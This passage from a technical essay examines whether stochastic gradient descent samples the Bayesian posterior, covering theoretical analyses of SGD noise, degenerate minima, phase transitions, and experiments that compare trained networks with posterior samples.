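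*My impression of singular learning theory*, an online essay, treats it as a basic fact that the long-run distribution of SGD is a Gibbs distribution, which would make it a version of the posterior. This is true only under strong conditions. For the position of an SGD run to be a sample from the posterior, it is enough that:

- The loss includes the prior's share, and the steps are small enough for the SDE to describe SGD.
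- The gradient noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point.
- The temperature ησ²/(2B) equals 1/n.
- The run lasts long enough to move between basins many times, or the starting points are already spread over the basins in the right proportions.

With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and σ² = 1, the right temperature requires η = 0.004. At η = 0.1 the temperature is 25 times too high, so if the other conditions hold and the prior is flat, SGD samples the posterior that the same average loss would give with 2,000 examples. Researchers call a posterior with a changed temperature "tempered". In the example with basins A and B, the wrong temperature alone could change which basin has more weight.

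Smith and Le connect SGD to the posterior through Langevin dynamics. They show that noise of equal strength in all directions drives parameters toward regions with large posterior weight. They acknowledge that SGD's sampling noise isn't equal in all directions, but propose that it has a similar effect. The gradient would then push parameters toward deep minima and the noise toward broad ones, so some intermediate batch size should give the best test accuracy.

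They found such a peak in a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the dataset size above about 20,000 examples. At a fixed learning rate, the best temperature of SGD therefore fell as 1/n, as the posterior's does. This supports the idea that the noise level matters, but it doesn't test whether SGD visits basins with the posterior's probabilities.

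Mandt and colleagues worked out how closely SGD can match the posterior around one minimum. Let C be the covariance of the single-example gradients. Under the assumptions described in the first section, the covariance Σ of the run's position satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) · C

The posterior around the minimum has covariance H⁻¹/n. Substituting this for Σ shows that the two covariances match only if C is 2B/(ηn) times the identity matrix, which means the noise must be equal in all directions and at the right temperature.

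If the noise is instead proportional to the Hessian, SGD spreads equally far in every direction, while the posterior spreads farther where the surface is flatter. Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. At that learning rate, if C equals H and two directions have curvatures 10 and 0.1, the variance of SGD is about twice the posterior's in the steep direction and a fiftieth of it in the flat one. Momentum changes the overall scale of the spread but not its shape. Multiplying each gradient by a suitably scaled inverse of C would correct the shape, but C has no inverse if some directions have no noise.

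Their analysis also requires positive curvature in every direction, so it excludes connected valleys. It describes a run near one minimum, so it can't be used to predict how runs divide among several.

### The function that SGD minimizes instead

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, studied SGD with noise whose strength can vary by direction and from point to point. They write the long-run density of SGD as exp(−Φ(θ)/T), where T = η/(2B) and Φ is called the potential. This distribution minimizes the average of Φ minus T times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Bayesian inference with a flat prior minimizes the same kind of expression, but with the loss in place of Φ. They prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point.

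Around a quadratic minimum with curvature hᵢ and noise variance Dᵢ in direction i, the potential is

Φ = Σ hᵢθᵢ²/(2Dᵢ)

as long as the noise and the curvature have the same principal directions. If Dᵢ = hᵢ, this is a round bowl, whatever the shape of the loss.

Noise that varies from place to place can also shift probability between regions. On a flat one-dimensional floor, the long-run density is proportional to 1/D. If D is 1 on the left half and 4 on the right half, a run spends 80% of its time on the left, although a posterior with a flat prior gives each half 50%. In this example Φ = T ln D, which depends on the temperature, although Chaudhari and Soatto state that Φ does not. Changing the learning rate or batch size therefore changes the function that SGD minimizes.

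They measured the noise covariance in small image networks and found that its rank was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of parameters. This violates the equal-noise condition. It also casts doubt on their assumption that SGD has a single long-run distribution. If some direction has neither slope nor noise, a run never moves along it, so the run's final position depends on where it started.

Unequal noise can also make a run circulate instead of wandering without direction. To test this, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 passes through the data. They found slow periodic components in the movement of the weights, and correlations between positions far apart in time. Slow drift along nearly flat directions could also produce these correlations, so the results aren't conclusive evidence for closed loops. Near a quadratic minimum, loops can't occur if the noise has exactly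 the same principal directions as the Hessian.

In their best-known illustration, a run circles the saddle between two wells. They built it by adding a rotating force to the gradient of a potential. The combined force isn't the gradient of any loss function, so the example shows what circulation looks like but not that SGD on a real loss would circle a saddle.

### The claim that SGD samples a tempered posterior

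Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that the posterior and SGD are closely related after all. They compare late training to diffusion through a porous material, in which a particle's typical distance from its start grows as t^(1/w). Brownian motion has w = 2, and obstacles make w larger. They set

w = 2λ/s

where λ is the learning coefficient of the region and s, the spectral dimension, measures how fast the run spreads into new territory. For a chosen length scale ξ, the strength of the diffusion is then D = ξ^(2−w), and the steady state within the region is proportional to exp(−L/D) in suitable units. Raising this density to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. They conclude that SGD samples a tempered posterior, limited by how accessible each region is.

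Once D is a single constant, however, the steady state is the Gibbs distribution, so the result depends on whether SGD noise acts like a constant. The proof starts from noise proportional to (η/B)H and relies on this matrix being arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity for a low learning rate or a large batch, which is true only because all its entries approach zero. If two directions have noise variances of 1 and 0.01, dividing both by 1,000 makes their difference tiny but leaves one 100 times the other. The shape of the steady state depends on this ratio, so the argument doesn't justify replacing the matrix with a constant.

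The steady state is only local because the derivation assumes that D, and therefore λ, is constant throughout the region. Inside such a region, λ sets the temperature but can't make some points more accessible than others. A local steady state doesn't describe how runs divide among regions with different λ, which depends on where they start and how often they cross between regions. The published abstract qualifies the steady state with "if it exists", and the paper notes that label noise could keep probability flowing so that a run never reaches equilibrium.

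Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion model on language and image networks. The power law fitted the movement of the weights with an R² of at least 0.98 in the models they tabulate. They also found that s is at most λ, as they had predicted. But they calculated s by multiplying the measured growth exponent by 2λ, so λ cancels out of the comparison, which only shows that the exponent is at most 1/2. The strong correlation they report on MNIST between the average learning coefficient and the total distance moved is better evidence that λ matters.

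They trained many copies of a small network on a synthetic two-class dataset and sorted the solutions into clusters. They then compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with an approximate posterior obtained from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of SGD with added noise. The cluster with the most SGD runs was not the one with the most posterior probability, but after correction with ξ = 0.5 the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009.

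This is weak support, because they chose ξ by how well the theory fitted the same SGD runs. They also compare clusters, while the derivation applies within one region. They say that D is larger where λ is small, but this is true only if ξ is greater than 1. At the fitted value of 0.5, D is smaller where λ is small.

### What could draw SGD to the most degenerate points

Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate ones as the number of training examples n grows. A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* objected that SGD need not do this. The commenter understood why SGD would be drawn to broad basins in general, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the special points where several such basins intersect.

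A model from the same discussion helps to test this. Its output is uv times the input, and the correct output is always 0. The solutions form two lines, u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the most degenerate point, (0, 0). As in the two-weight model of an earlier section, gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so a run ends at (0, 0) only if |u| = |v| at the start.

Label noise, however, moves the run along its line to the crossing, because it shrinks u² − v² just as it did in that model. With inputs of 1, η = 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, the run is almost exactly at (0, 0) after a million steps.

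The posterior concentrates much more slowly. With a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, only about 39% of the posterior mass lies within 0.1 of the crossing in both coordinates after a million examples. SGD can therefore concentrate near a degenerate point more strongly than the posterior does.

The mechanism fails if the output is u²v² times the input. All first derivatives of the output are then zero on both lines, so label noise can't move a run that has reached either line. The posterior still concentrates at the crossing as n grows.

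*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations with one or two parameters and noisy labels. In a valley with quadratically rising sides, runs zigzagged along the floor to the most degenerate point. In a valley with zero curvature in every direction, they stopped partway along, although no barrier separated them from the most degenerate point. The paper's explanation is that the noise is tied to curvature, so it vanishes in degenerate directions.

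In one dimension, SGD runs left an ordinary minimum for a degenerate one if the learning rate was above a threshold. They left more readily when the ordinary minimum was sharper, even though the barrier was then higher. The batch size had little effect. Under Kramers' formula, it should matter as much as the learning rate, so these escapes seem to come more from exceeding the stability limit than from rare climbs over a barrier. When both minima were degenerate, no simulated run left the less degenerate one, while the posterior moved to the more degenerate one.

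These models are far simpler than a neural network. In the uv example, all the solutions also make the same predictions, so reaching the crossing doesn't improve generalization.

### Transitions in the posterior and in training

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares SGD with the posterior in a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and reconstructs them. Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and at many critical points these vectors form a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves one input out, has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher by 3/2 because it fixes two weights and a bias that can vary freely in the pentagon.

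The loss and λ alone predict that the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Including an estimate of the constant terms raises this to 601, so those terms aren't negligible at this size. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior numerically, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. (The likelihood printed in the paper has a factor of 1/2 that the loss lacks. With that factor the prediction would be about 1,300, so the agreement assumes that the sampler left it out.)

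Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square. The loss dropped suddenly between plateaus that matched the polygons and their variants. The estimated λ rose at each drop. Runs moved from squares to pentagons, but the researchers never observed one move from a pentagon to a hexagon. By their formula, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples. They suggest that SGD may be unlikely to make this move at any given step, and note that regions between which the posterior switches can be far apart or separated by high barriers.

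They therefore propose only a one-way relationship, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD moves from one such region to another during training, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw but was inconclusive for two.

This agreement doesn't require SGD to act like a Bayesian sampler. If solutions with lower loss also tend to have a higher λ, any method that lowers the loss will usually move in the same direction as the posterior. Ordinary gradient descent could produce the same sequence of plateaus by moving from saddle to saddle.

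Another difference is that the posterior switches regions as the number of examples grows, whereas SGD does so as the number of training steps grows, often on a fixed dataset. Murfet, a coauthor of the paper, told AXRP that expecting one kind of transition from the other "is not a theoretically justified step at this point". He regards the link as a prediction to test by experiment. He also described a language model with about three million parameters whose training went through four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve.

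## Experiments that compare trained networks with posterior samples

The theory in the previous section gives no general reason to expect SGD to sample from the posterior, but the networks it finds could still be distributed much like posterior samples in practice. To test this, researchers have trained small networks many thousands of times and compared the results with the posterior.

### Comparing predictions instead of parameters

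*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares functions instead of parameters, because two runs almost never end at the same one of a network's many equivalent weight settings. It defines a function by the labels a network gives to a fixed test set. With two classes and 100 test images, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and there are about 10³⁰ such strings.

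The prior probability P(f) of a function f is the probability that a network with random weights computes it. If f fits the training set S, its posterior probability is

P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. Functions that don't fit have a posterior probability of zero. If two functions both fit and their prior probabilities are 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²³, the first is 1,000 times as probable under the posterior.

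This definition combines all the basins and valleys whose networks give the same labels, so the comparison can't show whether SGD reached a flat or sharp minimum, or which of several equivalent minima it reached. It also ignores how confident each prediction is and what the network would predict for inputs outside the test set.

### Estimating the two probabilities

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first pass in which the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded the network's labels on 100 test images and treated each distinct set of labels as a function. They estimated SGD's probability of finding a function as the share of a million runs that produced it.

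Estimating the posterior by drawing random weights would take far too long, because almost no random network fits 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, each output is a sum of many small contributions, so the outputs on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs on two images are correlated. Standard formulas give the distribution of the test outputs once the training outputs are known.

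For example, suppose that the outputs on a training image and a test image each have variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. If the training output must equal 1, the test output has mean 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The test output is then positive with probability 98%, so the test image almost always gets the same label as the training image.

This calculation differs from the definition above, which only requires correct training labels. If the training output just has to be positive, the test output has only an 86% chance of being positive, because many accepted networks classify the training image correctly by a narrow margin. Mingard and colleagues used fixed targets of 1 and −1 for networks trained with squared error. For cross-entropy they required only correct labels, but this posterior has no exact formula, so they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation.

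### How closely SGD matched the posterior

The table compares the main experiment with one in which Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. The last two rows give the share of each distribution that belongs to functions found by both methods.

| | Correct labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 100 | 50 |
| Average test error, trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
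| Average test error, posterior | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Share of the posterior on shared functions | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Share of training runs on shared functions | 97.70% | 24.3% |

With correct labels, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Each function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. This difference is small compared with the full range, since the average function that fits the training set has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. But it could still mean that a function has a probability of 5% under one method and 50% under the other.

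With 20% random labels, about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Limited sampling can't easily explain this, because the training runs reached almost all of the functions that are probable under the posterior, as well as many improbable ones.

Mingard and colleagues base their explanation on volume. If some functions take up vastly more of the parameter space than others, random starts are likely to lead to them even if SGD has other biases. Random labels make these differences smaller, so other influences on SGD matter more. This explanation doesn't require SGD to reach a long-run distribution, so it can apply to runs that stop as soon as they fit the data.

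Mingard and colleagues also found clear correlations between the posterior and training on other small problems, using convolutional networks on clothing images, a recurrent network on film reviews and a network on radar data. The two changed together when the researchers altered the architecture. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, lowered a convolutional network's average error from 2.25% to 1.96% and raised the probability of one particular low-error function under both the posterior and training.

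### Effects of the optimizer

Batch size changed the test error even though the posterior stayed the same. With the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss, the average test error on the digit task was 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches instead gave lower test errors.

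Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They separate why overparameterized networks generalize at all from how to improve a network that already does. The posterior can account for most of the drop from 50% error to 2%, which concerns the first question. But it doesn't predict a 2.4-fold difference in error, which is large for someone choosing a batch size.

### Functions too rare to measure

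A million runs are too few to measure a probability much below one in a million. For less probable functions, Mingard and colleagues took the correct labels, flipped some at random, and estimated the posterior probability of the resulting labeling. This probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors, over hundreds of orders of magnitude. It has to fall steeply for the posterior to generalize well, because only about one in 10²⁵ possible labelings has three errors or fewer.

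The claim that SGD follows the same curve was only a conjecture. The posterior estimates are also rough, since they summed to about 0.1 over all functions instead of 1.

Larger test sets make direct measurement impossible, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. If the most common labeling of 100 images appeared in 10% of runs, and errors on different images were independent, the most common labeling of 10,000 similar images would appear in about one run in 10¹⁰⁰.

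The Gaussian process also describes an infinitely wide network, not the trained one. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to reduce the difference and cite evidence that the approximation is accurate for the prior. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) object that an argument requiring infinite width doesn't apply to practical networks.

### Guessing weights until they fit

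For very small training sets, one can sample the posterior of a finite network by guess and check, which means drawing random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used this method to test whether good generalization depends on SGD. Their "volume hypothesis" is that solutions that generalize well take up much more of the parameter space than solutions that don't.

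Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The training sets had to be this small because a random labeling of n images is correct with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 4 billion for 32 images. They showed that the network could also fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. The random solutions nevertheless classified test images much more accurately than chance, and about as accurately as SGD's solutions with the same training loss.

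The condition "at the same training loss" matters because, as Chiang and colleagues state, SGD does much better when the networks aren't sorted by loss, since most random solutions have a higher loss. They also tested other gradient-free methods on larger training sets and found similar accuracy, but they note that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein also found that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from much larger weights than usual, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny soon after the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD practically stops. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change this network's predicted classes.

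They trained 2,000 LeNets with each method to tell zeros from sevens, using 16 images:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

With standard weights, SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as guess and check. When Peleg and Hein used the random solutions as starting points for SGD, accuracy improved in almost every case. SGD therefore found better solutions than typical ones, even when it started from a typical one.

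### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network, using up to 32 training images. Widening the networks made SGD more accurate but left the accuracy of guess and check almost unchanged. The probability that a random network fits the data also stayed the same. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Deepening the networks made guess and check less accurate, and SGD's accuracy either stayed the same or fell, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

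Chiang and colleagues reported that width helps random solutions too. Peleg and Hein traced the disagreement to how the earlier study adjusted the loss for weight size before comparing networks at equal loss. A different adjustment reversed the trend. The average accuracy over all networks is the safer measure because it needs no adjustment.

These results seem to conflict with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in two ways. First, many poor functions fit 16 training images, whereas 10,000 images rule most of them out. Mingard and colleagues saw closer agreement as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Second, guess and check accepts networks that are barely right, while their main experiment conditioned on outputs near 1 or −1. As the two-image example showed, this difference alone can change the error from 14% to 2%.

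### Recent theory of random solutions

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guess and check can fail to generalize where gradient descent succeeds. They studied how to recover a low-rank matrix, one whose rows are combinations of a few patterns, from fewer measurements than it has entries. Their model is a product of weight matrices, optionally with an activation function such as tanh between them. As the width grows, the solutions that guess and check finds become no better than random weights that ignore the training data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalizes well on such problems.

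The reason is easiest to see in a product of two matrices, where each entry is a sum over the hidden units. With many units, the entries become independent Gaussian variables. In the infinite-width limit, the network is a Gaussian process, and conditioning on the training measurements gives a posterior with no information about the other measurements.

Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with suitably scaled Gaussian weights, random solutions generalize better as layers are added, and perfectly in the limit. A product of many random matrices is dominated by a few directions, which suits a low-rank target. But in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, depth made random solutions worse. The effect of depth therefore seems to depend on whether the functions that deep random networks tend to compute resemble the target.

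A positive result came from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They draw weights uniformly from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit the data in a ReLU network of width W and depth D. Suppose that a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the true function. The probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then, with high probability, at most of order

wdWD/n

where n is the number of training examples and the expression leaves out logarithms and constants. The large network can contain the small one in a great many ways, because most of the weights between unused units can vary freely. Solutions that agree with the small network therefore take up a large volume.

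For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product is 300,000, compared with about 9 million weights in the large network, but the bound still becomes useful only with well over 300,000 examples. The bound also grows with width, so it is consistent with the finding that width doesn't help random solutions. Madhow and Wang extend the result to wrong training labels, but when a fixed fraction ε of labels is wrong, their bound is of order Wε. At a width of 1,000, this bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

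Neither theorem shows that SGD picks solutions at random. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites Mingard and colleagues as evidence that SGD resembles uniform sampling over solutions that fit the training data. The main experiment by Mingard and colleagues doesn't quite show this, because its posterior gave more weight to outputs near the targets than to outputs that only had the correct sign.

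### Monte Carlo samples from finite networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can sample the posterior of a finite network without approximating it by a simpler distribution. It treats the parameters as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion across the loss surface. It then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that ensures the samples follow the posterior in the long run. Each step of the simulation needs the gradient on the full dataset, so the method takes a very large amount of computation.

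Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in 2021 on 512 specialized processors, for networks including a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, averaging the predictions of many posterior samples was more accurate than using either a single SGD-trained network or an ensemble, which averages several independently trained networks. The ensemble's predictions were about as close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the predictions of some posterior samplers that need less compute, but were still clearly different.

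Averaging improves accuracy even if every member comes from the same distribution, so the comparison with the ensemble is fairer than the one with a single SGD network. Even this experiment can't show how the posterior probability is divided among basins. The chains moved between different predictions more easily than between distant parameter settings, so they may have represented the posterior over functions well without visiting every region of the posterior over parameters.

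The posterior average did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Izmailov and colleagues explained why in a second 2021 paper. If a pixel is black in every training image, the data contain no information about the weights attached to it, so the posterior for those weights equals the prior. Suppose 100 such weights feed into one hidden unit, each with a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If noise sets all 100 pixels to 1, the input to that unit changes by a random amount of typical size 1. Training with a penalty on large weights avoids this problem because it shrinks the unused weights toward zero.

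### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that posterior samples of finite networks predicted worse than SGD. They got better predictions by sharpening the posterior, which they did by raising its density to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. This improvement became known as the cold-posterior effect. At T = 0.1, a solution twice as probable as another becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable. As T approaches zero, the samples gather at the minimum of the loss plus a term from the prior, which is also the target of ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

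If the model and prior were right, the true posterior should predict best on average. Researchers have therefore looked for ways in which the standard setup is wrong:

- *Data augmentation.* Training on random crops and flips shows the network many versions of each image, but the usual formula still counts each image once. A lower temperature gives the data more weight. Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence of the effect without augmentation.
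- *Curated labels.* Aitchison suggested in 2020 that datasets keep mainly images whose labels are clear. If three people must independently agree on a label that each would give with probability p, the probability of agreement is p³. The label then deserves the weight of three ordinary labels, which corresponds to T = 1/3 for the data's share of the posterior.
- *A poor prior.* Wenzel and colleagues suspected that independent Gaussian weights favor unrealistic functions. Sharpening the posterior reduces the harm if it gives more weight to solutions that the data support.

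Noci and colleagues tested these explanations in 2021 and found that artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior could each produce the effect, but none was necessary for it. The effect therefore probably has several causes. The posterior also isn't a single fixed standard for judging SGD, because its predictions depend on how researchers treat augmented images, labels and the prior.

### Why equal accuracy doesn't mean equal choices

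Equally accurate networks can misclassify different images. Mingard and colleagues found a clear example when they compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, a theory that describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. The kernel's average error on the digit task was 1.69%, between the posterior's 1.61% and SGD's 1.88%. Yet 34% of SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

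Agreement on the probabilities of whole functions is stronger evidence than agreement on accuracy, but it may add less than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, and that a few hard images caused most of them. Suppose two methods each misclassify image A in half of their runs, image B in a tenth, and no other images. If the errors are independent, both methods get everything right in 45% of runs, miss only A in 45%, only B in 5%, and both images in 5%. The two matching error rates are therefore enough to make the methods agree on the probability of every function.

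The results therefore support only the claim that, for small networks with plenty of cleanly labelled data, the architecture and the prior over weights already favor most of the functions that SGD finds. They don't show that SGD and the posterior would agree on unusual inputs. The BERT networks described earlier mostly agreed on ordinary examples but differed widely on sentences designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. If the test set contains no such examples, a comparison over functions does not distinguish networks that use different strategies.
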